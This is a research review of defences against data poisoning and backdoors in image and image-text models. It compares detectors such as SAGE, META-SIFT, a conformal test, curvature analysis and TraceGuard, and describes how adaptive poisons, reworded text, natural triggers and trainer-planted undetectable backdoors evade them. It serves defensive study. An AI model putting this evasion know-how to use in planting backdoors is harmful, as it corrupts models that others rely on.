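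The twelve attacks do not include Narcissus, Sleeper Agent or the checkerboard, although several of the researchers also worked on *Checkerboard*. Every tested attack on CIFAR-10 used at least 500 poisons. The checkerboard needs only 20, so SCR would have to estimate the shared shift from very few remainders. SCR's results are therefore strong evidence about attacks with hundreds of poisons, but weak evidence about the attacks that have been hardest to detect.

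SCR also assumes that the attacker has a single target class, since it looks for one class whose shift stands out from the rest. The researchers also evaluated an attack designed specifically against SCR, but separately from the twelve, so the averages do not include it.

At thirty verified images per class, the defender needs 300 for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. That is 0.6% of the training images for CIFAR-10, but 6% for the other two because they have many more classes. SCR found fewer poisons with much smaller sets. Other methods may need fewer images. *TED++* (2025), which checks at several layers whether an image's features stay close to those of its class, reports near-perfect detection with five verified images per class.

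### Adding confirmed poisons

A defender who has only clean images for comparison knows what is normal, but every departure from it looks suspicious. *SAGE* describes a detector of the same name that also uses a few confirmed poisons. For CIFAR-10, the defender needs 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

SAGE computes features with a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. During that training, the network had to predict each image's label from the labels of the images most similar to it, which taught it to place images of the same kind close together. The detector then applies the same rule to poisoning. If s is the cosine similarity between the suspect image and a verified one, the suspect's score is

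(the sum of e^(τs) over verified poisons) / (the sum of e^(τs) over all verified images),

where τ controls how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more.

If τ is 13 and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons and 0.6 to all 20 verified clean images, each poison counts about 49 times as much as each clean image, and the score is 98/118, or 0.83. If the similarity to the poisons is only 0.7, each poison counts 3.7 times as much and the score is 0.27, so SAGE keeps the image. SAGE examines 50,000 images in four minutes. It fits nothing to the 22 verified images, which are far too few to train a classifier.

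The researchers tested SAGE on three attacks that each aim to get one chosen image misclassified. The victim retrained only the last layer for feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, and the whole network for gradient matching. The table shows the results for 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, averaged over 20 trials.

| Attack (success rate without defence) | Detector | Poisons found | Clean images removed | Success rate after defence |
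|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (25%) | SAGE | 497 | 272 | 0% |
| | Deep k-NN | 85 | 188 | 10% |
| | EPIC | 454 | 8,736 | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope (100%) | SAGE | 496 | 336 | 0% |
| | Deep k-NN | 176 | 188 | 0% |
| | EPIC | 481 | 8,756 | 15% |
| Gradient matching (95%) | SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% |
| | Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 | 10% |
| | EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5% |

At each of the three budgets tested, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons while removing less than 2% of the dataset. None of the detectors it was compared with found as many poisons with so few false alarms.

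The success rates after defence are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 90.1%, although Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the images. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy by nearly five percentage points, so the defended networks may have been trained differently from the undefended ones. The numbers of poisons found are therefore better evidence for SAGE than the success rates.

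On Tiny-ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, but this cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

SAGE was less effective against backdoors. The next table gives attack success rates after each defence, in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. Without a defence, all four attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more.

| Attack | SAGE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
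|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 13.1 (92.8) | 9.9 (91.5) | 4.5 (53.6) |
| Fixed patch, hard images | 27.2 (94.9) | 80.7 (94.8) | 7.0 (55.1) |
| Blended overlay, hard images | 46.2 (94.7) | 56.8 (94.1) | 10.2 (45.9) |
| Sine wave, hard images | 34.0 (94.0) | 76.1 (94.5) | 7.2 (49.4) |

FLARE stopped the attacks most often, but only by discarding so much data that the networks misclassified about half of the clean test images. SAGE kept accuracy high but left backdoors that worked 13% to 46% of the time, which is still useful to an attacker who can try several images.

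One likely reason is that the poisons in the first three attacks all imitate a single target image, so two of them are a good guide to the rest. The backdoor poisons, chosen for being hard to classify, have little in common besides the trigger. SAGE's network has also never trained on the trigger, which prevents the attacker from corrupting it but makes the trigger's effect stand out less in the features.

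Activation Clustering did better against Narcissus than any of these, cutting the attack's success rate to 4.3% with 90.2% clean accuracy. In Lin, Yu and colleagues' tests, the same method found only 9% of the Narcissus poisons. Detection results for Narcissus thus vary between studies as much as its success rates do.

The verified clean images need to cover every class. In a separate test on the first three attacks, SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean images when it was given two verified clean images per class, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when the verified images were chosen at random. SAGE also relies on the remaining poisons resembling the confirmed ones. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, which would probably weaken the attack, but they have not tested this.

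### Whether people can verify the images

These detectors depend on someone being able to tell which images are clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), several of whom had also designed Narcissus, tested this in *META-SIFT* with 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. The researchers made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each. Three annotators inspected each set, looking at every image with its label and deciding whether it was clean. No annotator saw more than one set.

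The annotators missed 8% of the images with only a false label and 11% of those with both a trigger and a false label. They missed more than 86% of those with altered pixels and a correct label. They also rejected 9% of the clean images, so they were only slightly more likely to reject a correctly labelled poison than a clean image. The correctly labelled poisons came from Turner and colleagues' attack, the hidden trigger attack and three versions of Narcissus. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels square, and people might notice more in larger photographs.

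These error rates would be a problem for both SCR and SAGE. Suppose correctly labelled poisons make up 10% of a class, and inspectors accept 86% of them and 91% of the clean images. About 9.5% of the accepted images would then be poisons. SCR's 30 verified images for that class would include about three, and SCR could use them to reproduce the trigger's effect in other poisons, which would shrink the remainders it looks for. SAGE needs only two clean images from the class, but the chance that at least one is a poison would still be about 18%. The researchers did not test how SAGE performs when that happens.

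Other defences can fail if their trusted images contain even a few poisons. Zeng and colleagues added poisons to the trusted sets of five defences. With one poison among 100 trusted images, a detector that looks for unusual fine detail found 3.11% of poisons instead of 99.95%. Eight among 1,000 made a method for repairing backdoored models nearly useless, and the attack succeeded 82% of the time instead of 13%. The other three defences withstood somewhat more poisoning. Neural Cleanse, used here to repair a model, was tested with 3% of its trusted set poisoned, and a method for training on mislabelled data was tested with 20%.

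Confirmed poisons are even harder to obtain by inspection. If 1% of a dataset consists of correctly labelled poisons and inspectors notice 14% of them, they would have to look at about 1,400 images to flag two poisons. They would also flag about 130 clean images and could not tell which two were poisoned. *SAGE* suggests forensic analysis and investigations of security incidents as other sources. These are more plausible, but they usually begin after someone has noticed an attack.

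Software could choose the clean images instead, but the obvious methods are unreliable. Zeng and colleagues tried one that selects the images closest to a network's representation of a typical class member. Against Narcissus, all 100 images it selected from the target class were poisoned, because the trigger moves images closer to that representation.

META-SIFT tries to split the dataset so that a network trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Training on clean images does not teach a network to classify poisons correctly, so the worst split should put the poisons in the second part. Because trying every split is impossible, META-SIFT trains a small second network to give each image a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for images that the main network learns poorly from the rest. It repeats this five times, checks the weights on randomly cropped, flipped and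 blurred copies, and keeps the images with the highest average weights.

On CIFAR-10, META-SIFT selected 1,000 images without including any poisons from any of twelve attacks. One of the attacks was Narcissus with 10% of the target class poisoned, where 100 images chosen at random from that class would have included about ten poisons. META-SIFT can reliably select about 5% of a dataset, which would be enough for SCR on CIFAR-10 but not quite on Tiny-ImageNet. It stops working when half the images in a class are poisons.

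META-SIFT is much better at finding images that are certainly clean than at finding poisons. *SAGE* used it in reverse, removing the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, and caught at most 105 of 500 poisons.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to hide poisons from META-SIFT by adding computed noise, but the detector still selected none of them as clean. However, the noise cut the Narcissus attack's success rate to below 10%, so that test is weak evidence about disguised poisons that still work. The visible patch still worked about 90% of the time, which makes it the better test, though human inspectors already catch most poisons of that kind.

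## Whether a poison that works can always be detected

Attackers have designed poisons to get past particular detectors, and researchers have responded with new detectors. A proof could settle whether every working poison can be detected by some test. The proofs in two recent papers cover different tests and assume the defender has different data, though their conclusions seem to conflict.

### A test that compares two datasets

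In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) consider an originally clean dataset that someone may have altered. The defender has both versions and checks whether they support different labels for the same image.

The method builds on conformal prediction, which produces a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. It needs a non-conformity score, a number that is higher when an image and a label fit the dataset less well. To judge a label y for an image x, the defender compares its score with those of the dataset's n images, each with its own label. The p-value is

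p(x, y) = (the number of scores at least as high, counting its own)/(n + 1).

If the dataset has 99 images and four of them score higher than x does with the label "deer", the p-value of "deer" is 5/100, or 0.05. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above a threshold ε.

The method requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The prediction set for a new image from the same source then omits the true label with probability at most ε, by the same ranking argument that limits RPP's false positives.

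The Conformal Separability Test calculates two p-values for each label, one from the clean dataset and one from the suspect dataset, and keeps the smaller. It then takes the largest of these numbers. If that is no higher than ε, the two prediction sets have no label in common, and the test flags the image. Here is an invented example for a truck with a trigger:

| Label | Clean dataset | Suspect dataset | Smaller value |
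|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Deer | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Bird | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The largest of the smaller values is 0.04, so with ε at 0.1 the test flags the image.

Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an image, at a level r, if it meets two conditions. With the clean dataset, the attacker's label must have a p-value below r and below the true label's. With the poisoned dataset, the attacker's label must have a p-value above r, and every other label must be at r or below. The truck meets both conditions at r = 0.1. "Deer" was implausible before poisoning and is the only plausible label after it. The sets of plausible labels before and after poisoning therefore have no label in common, so the test must flag the image.

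Without poisoning, the proof limits the chance of this result to 1 − (1 − ε)², or 19% when ε is 0.1. It assumes the two comparisons are independent, which is not strictly true when both involve the same test image. Adding the two error probabilities avoids this assumption and gives almost the same limit, 20%.

The proof assumes nothing about the trigger or the attacker's computing power. It depends mostly on its definition of "effective", which uses the same p-values as the test. An attack can succeed without meeting that definition. Suppose the poisoned dataset gave "deer" a p-value of 0.50 and "truck" 0.30. The network might well answer "deer", but "truck" would be plausible under both datasets, so the test would pass the image.

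### How often the test missed an attack

Esfandiari and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, using a small patch and false labels. They tested 500 triggered and 500 clean images that the networks had not trained on. The table gives their results in per cent for ε = 0.1.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
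|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 68.95 | 47.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 97.57 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| GTSRB | 0.002 | 1.54 | 99.5 | 0.16 |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 87.77 | 27.1 | 0.16 |
| GTSRB | 1 | 99.98 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

The test rarely missed a triggered image when the attack almost always worked, but it did worse against attacks that succeeded less consistently. At the lowest poison rate on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 69% of triggered images and the test flagged 52%. Some of the successful attacks it missed were probably like the truck that still looked plausible as a truck.

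On CIFAR-10, a poison rate of 0.002% is one image. But the attack apparently poisoned a newly chosen image in each epoch, so over 200 epochs the network could have been trained on 200 different images containing the trigger. An attacker who can only alter stored images could not do this.

The score's formula, as printed, divides the uncertainty of the network's whole answer, measured as entropy, by the part that the label being scored contributes. With two classes and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives the likely label a score of 5.6 and the unlikely one 1.2, which is the wrong way round. The experiments may have used a different version.

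The researchers also tested Witches' Brew, a gradient-matching attack that targets a single unaltered image. They trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned networks with a poison rate of 1.1%, and the attack succeeded 35% of the time. With ε at 0.15, the test had a false negative rate of 9% and a false positive rate of 3%. A defender who tested the right image could therefore usually detect the attack, even though the poisoned images had correct labels and only tiny pixel changes.

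That defender needs clean reference data, which in these experiments was the same training set before poisoning, so comparing the files would have revealed every altered image. The test would be more useful for a dataset that had also changed for legitimate reasons, but the researchers did not try this, and they do not know how little clean data would be enough. The test also flags images given to the finished model, not the poisons in the training set, so it can't find anything until the defender comes across the trigger or the targeted image.

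### Poisons that leave the loss almost flat

In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) studied a trace of a backdoor that a defender might find in a single suspect network. A backdoored network can be unusually sensitive to pixel changes that resemble the trigger. The loss then curves sharply in the direction of those changes, so a defender can search for the direction of greatest curvature.

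Granziol analysed this with kernel regression, a simpler method that he uses as an exact model of very wide networks. It predicts an image's label from its similarity to each training image. For the exponential kernel, the similarity is

exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

where r is the distance between two images and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose the attacker plants a tight cluster of mislabelled poisons, and a triggered test image lies at distance r from it. If the poisons change the model's output for that image by E, which Granziol calls their efficacy, the curvature they cause is

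(r²/ℓ⁴) × E².

Doubling the efficacy therefore quadruples the curvature, so a stronger attack is easier to detect. Distance from the poisons matters just as much. Let ℓ be 1 and E be 0.6. At a distance of one length scale the curvature is 1 × 0.36 = 0.36, and at a tenth of a length scale it is 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036, a hundred times smaller for the same efficacy. This is because the model's output forms a hill around the poisons, and near the top the output is high but the slope is almost flat.

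Poisons also work better when they are closer. Moving the same number of poisons from one length scale away to a tenth of a length scale raises the similarity from 0.61 to 0.995, which increases the efficacy by about 64%, yet the curvature still falls 37-fold.

The poison becomes visible only when its curvature exceeds the curvature that clean data already cause. If that background is 0.05, a poison at one length scale becomes visible once its efficacy reaches about 0.22. At a tenth of a length scale, it would need an efficacy of 2.2, but efficacy cannot exceed about 1 if the false label has a value of 1. The attack can therefore work perfectly without ever becoming visible. This does not happen in a linear model, because its ratio of curvature to squared efficacy does not shrink in this way.

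The formula leaves out a part of the curvature that is proportional to the model's error on the image. This part is small if the defender measures the loss with the attacker's label, but may not be small with the true label. The result also depends on triggered images being very close to the poisons. Two different pictures with the same patch are far apart in pixels, so Granziol looked at a trained network's features instead. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, the average clean image of each other class lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's average. With the trigger, the distance was 1.1 to 1.8. The trigger clearly draws images together, but we can't tell from these figures whether the images are close enough for the theory to apply, because we don't have a length scale in the same units.

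### A delay in practice, and a costly defence

Granziol then trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a small L-shaped trigger and false labels. As he raised the poison rate, the attack began to work before the trigger appeared in the direction of greatest curvature. This delay is a weaker result than the permanent invisibility the theory allows. In some runs the trigger later moved to the direction with the second or third greatest curvature and the attack kept working, so a defender should check several directions.

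He also tried a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. It is harder for people to see than the L-shape, but it seemed easier to find from the curvature, where a grid pattern appeared even when only 0.1% of the images were poisoned.

Granziol's proposed defence adds a penalty to the training loss for the model's sensitivity to small pixel changes. He proved that this weakens poisons of this kind but also reduces the model's ability to fit its data. Random crops and flips did little alone but made the penalty more effective. The table gives results, in per cent, for the penalty combined with crops and flips when 2% of the images are poisoned.

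| Penalty strength | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85 | 82.10 | 84.19 | 88.18 |
| 30,000 | 79.18 | 71.96 | 82.28 | 81.99 |
| 100,000 | 75.17 | 6.63 | 79.05 | 70.68 |

At 90 epochs, going from the weakest penalty to the strongest nearly stopped the attack and lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The full loss is larger, since even the weakest penalty lowers accuracy somewhat. Longer training recovered 3.9 points under the strongest penalty, but the attack then succeeded 71% of the time. The middle penalty gave almost the same result in a fifth of the training time. These figures do not support Granziol's claim that the combined defence produces the first networks immune to data poisoning. He also concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without making the model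 less expressive, but his proof covers this penalty and not defences that remove the poisons before training.

### Triggers that are also natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* raises a more basic objection to any general detector. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when something else was shown with a hat. But an innocent dataset might contain just as many photographs of cats in hats. If the same dataset could come from an attacker or an innocent source, no detector that uses only the dataset can determine which produced it.

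Some triggers work on networks that have not been poisoned. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes a CIFAR-10 network towards "deer". In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, used statistical controls to discard chance links, and found that the remaining patterns shifted networks' predictions in predictable ways. They derived the patterns from the data without optimising against any network, yet the effect carried over between architectures. These patterns may be much weaker than a planted trigger, because they can shift a prediction without controlling it.

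*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also traces such weaknesses to the data. Triggers that the researchers built to work on three clean ImageNet networks also worked on others. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* describes how an attacker can find objects that often appear alongside other things in ImageNet and turn them into triggers just by changing labels. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that a detector may flag a clean model with a natural weakness as backdoored.

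*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* does not conclude that detection is hopeless. It argues that a detector should state its assumption openly, and proposes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. The strength of a feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is the network's average performance on images with that feature after training on k examples of it. If performance on triggered images, judged by the attacker's label, rises from −4 with no poisons to 6 with 100, each poison adds 0.1 on average. An effective backdoor has to produce a steep rise somewhere. And if some natural feature were stronger still, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's own.

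To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affected the networks' answers on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another. An exact search would take too long, so they used a faster approximation, which the theoretical guarantee does not cover. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in one test.

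The retrained networks classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly across eight patch attacks, some of which kept the correct labels on the poisoned images. Without a defence, the figure was as low as 11%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one to three percentage points. All eight attacks poisoned at least 1.5% of the dataset, or 750 images, so the results are weak evidence about poisons that need very few images.

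The assumption failed in one test, where 5% of the images were mislabelled poisons. Even half the dataset contained enough of them for the network to learn the trigger fully, so adding another made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% instead of 50% restored the signal. The researchers could see that something had gone wrong because they knew which images were poisoned, but a real defender could not check in that way.

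### Where the proofs disagree

The two proofs are compatible when applied to the same poison. In the example with a distance of a tenth of a length scale, the poisons can change the output by almost 1 while causing hardly any curvature. A defender who looks only at curvature would miss them, but one who also has a clean model can see that its output differs from the poisoned model's, and the Conformal Separability Test requires only that difference.

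| | What the defender examines | What the defender must trust | Poisons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esfandiari and colleagues | two models' answers to the same image | a clean version of the dataset | any that make the false label the only plausible one |
| Granziol | the curvature of one model's loss | no clean model | tight clusters of mislabelled images |
| *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* | how training images reinforce one another | no clean images | those whose trigger is the strongest feature |

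The cats in hats are a harder case. If the clean version of the dataset has no hats and the suspect version has many, comparing them may well reveal the change, but it would reveal the same change if an honest contributor had added the pictures. The test would miss a tennis ball that already misleads the clean model, because both models would make the same mistake. The test therefore detects a difference between datasets, and the defender still has to decide whether anyone meant harm. The disagreement is over what counts as detection. Esfandiari and colleagues present their theorem as showing that effective poisoning can always be detected, but this holds only for someone with a trusted version to compare.

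These results also assume that the defender can train on the data or at least examine how a model responds to it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that an attacker who instead trains the model for the victim can produce one that looks exactly like an honestly trained model, yet misclassifies any image after a small change that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The attacker only needs to manipulate the random choices made during training, so even proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure would not rule out a backdoor. Cleaning the dataset cannot help, because the backdoor does not come from the data.

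### Whether success costs stealth

In practice, successful poisons might still tend to be easier to find. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this on datasets that pair images with text. They argue that a few poisons can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, and that this should leave patterns across the dataset. For example, poisons that repeat a phrase have similar texts but unrelated images.

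They made weak, intermediate and fully successful versions of each of five attacks, with the same share of poisons and the same method of construction. Measures of these shared patterns moved further from their normal values as the attacks grew stronger. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best measure for each attack detected between 28% and 100% of the successful poisons. A measure of how well each image matched its own text detected at most 13%, however successful the attack was. More successful attacks were therefore easier to detect, but only with a suitable measure, and which measure was suitable differed between attacks.

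The detector TraceGuard combines six such measures and doesn't require training the victim's model. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean pairs. But in one attack, it removed 91% of the poisons and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

Li, Xiao and colleagues also gave attackers full knowledge of the detector, TraceGuard. One attack, adapted in both its images and its wording, hid 99% of its poisons, but its success rate before any filtering fell from 87% to 8%. One would expect this if whatever makes a poison work also leaves the traces. For another attack, TraceGuard found only 13% of the poisons after a change of wording. The reworded attack succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering, compared with 1.6% for the original version. That is roughly half the original version's success rate without filtering, which was about 31%.

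TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from unpoisoned datasets, and 20% when the pairs came from a mixture of sources. Ordinary captions repeat phrases too, and the detector could not distinguish these from planted ones.
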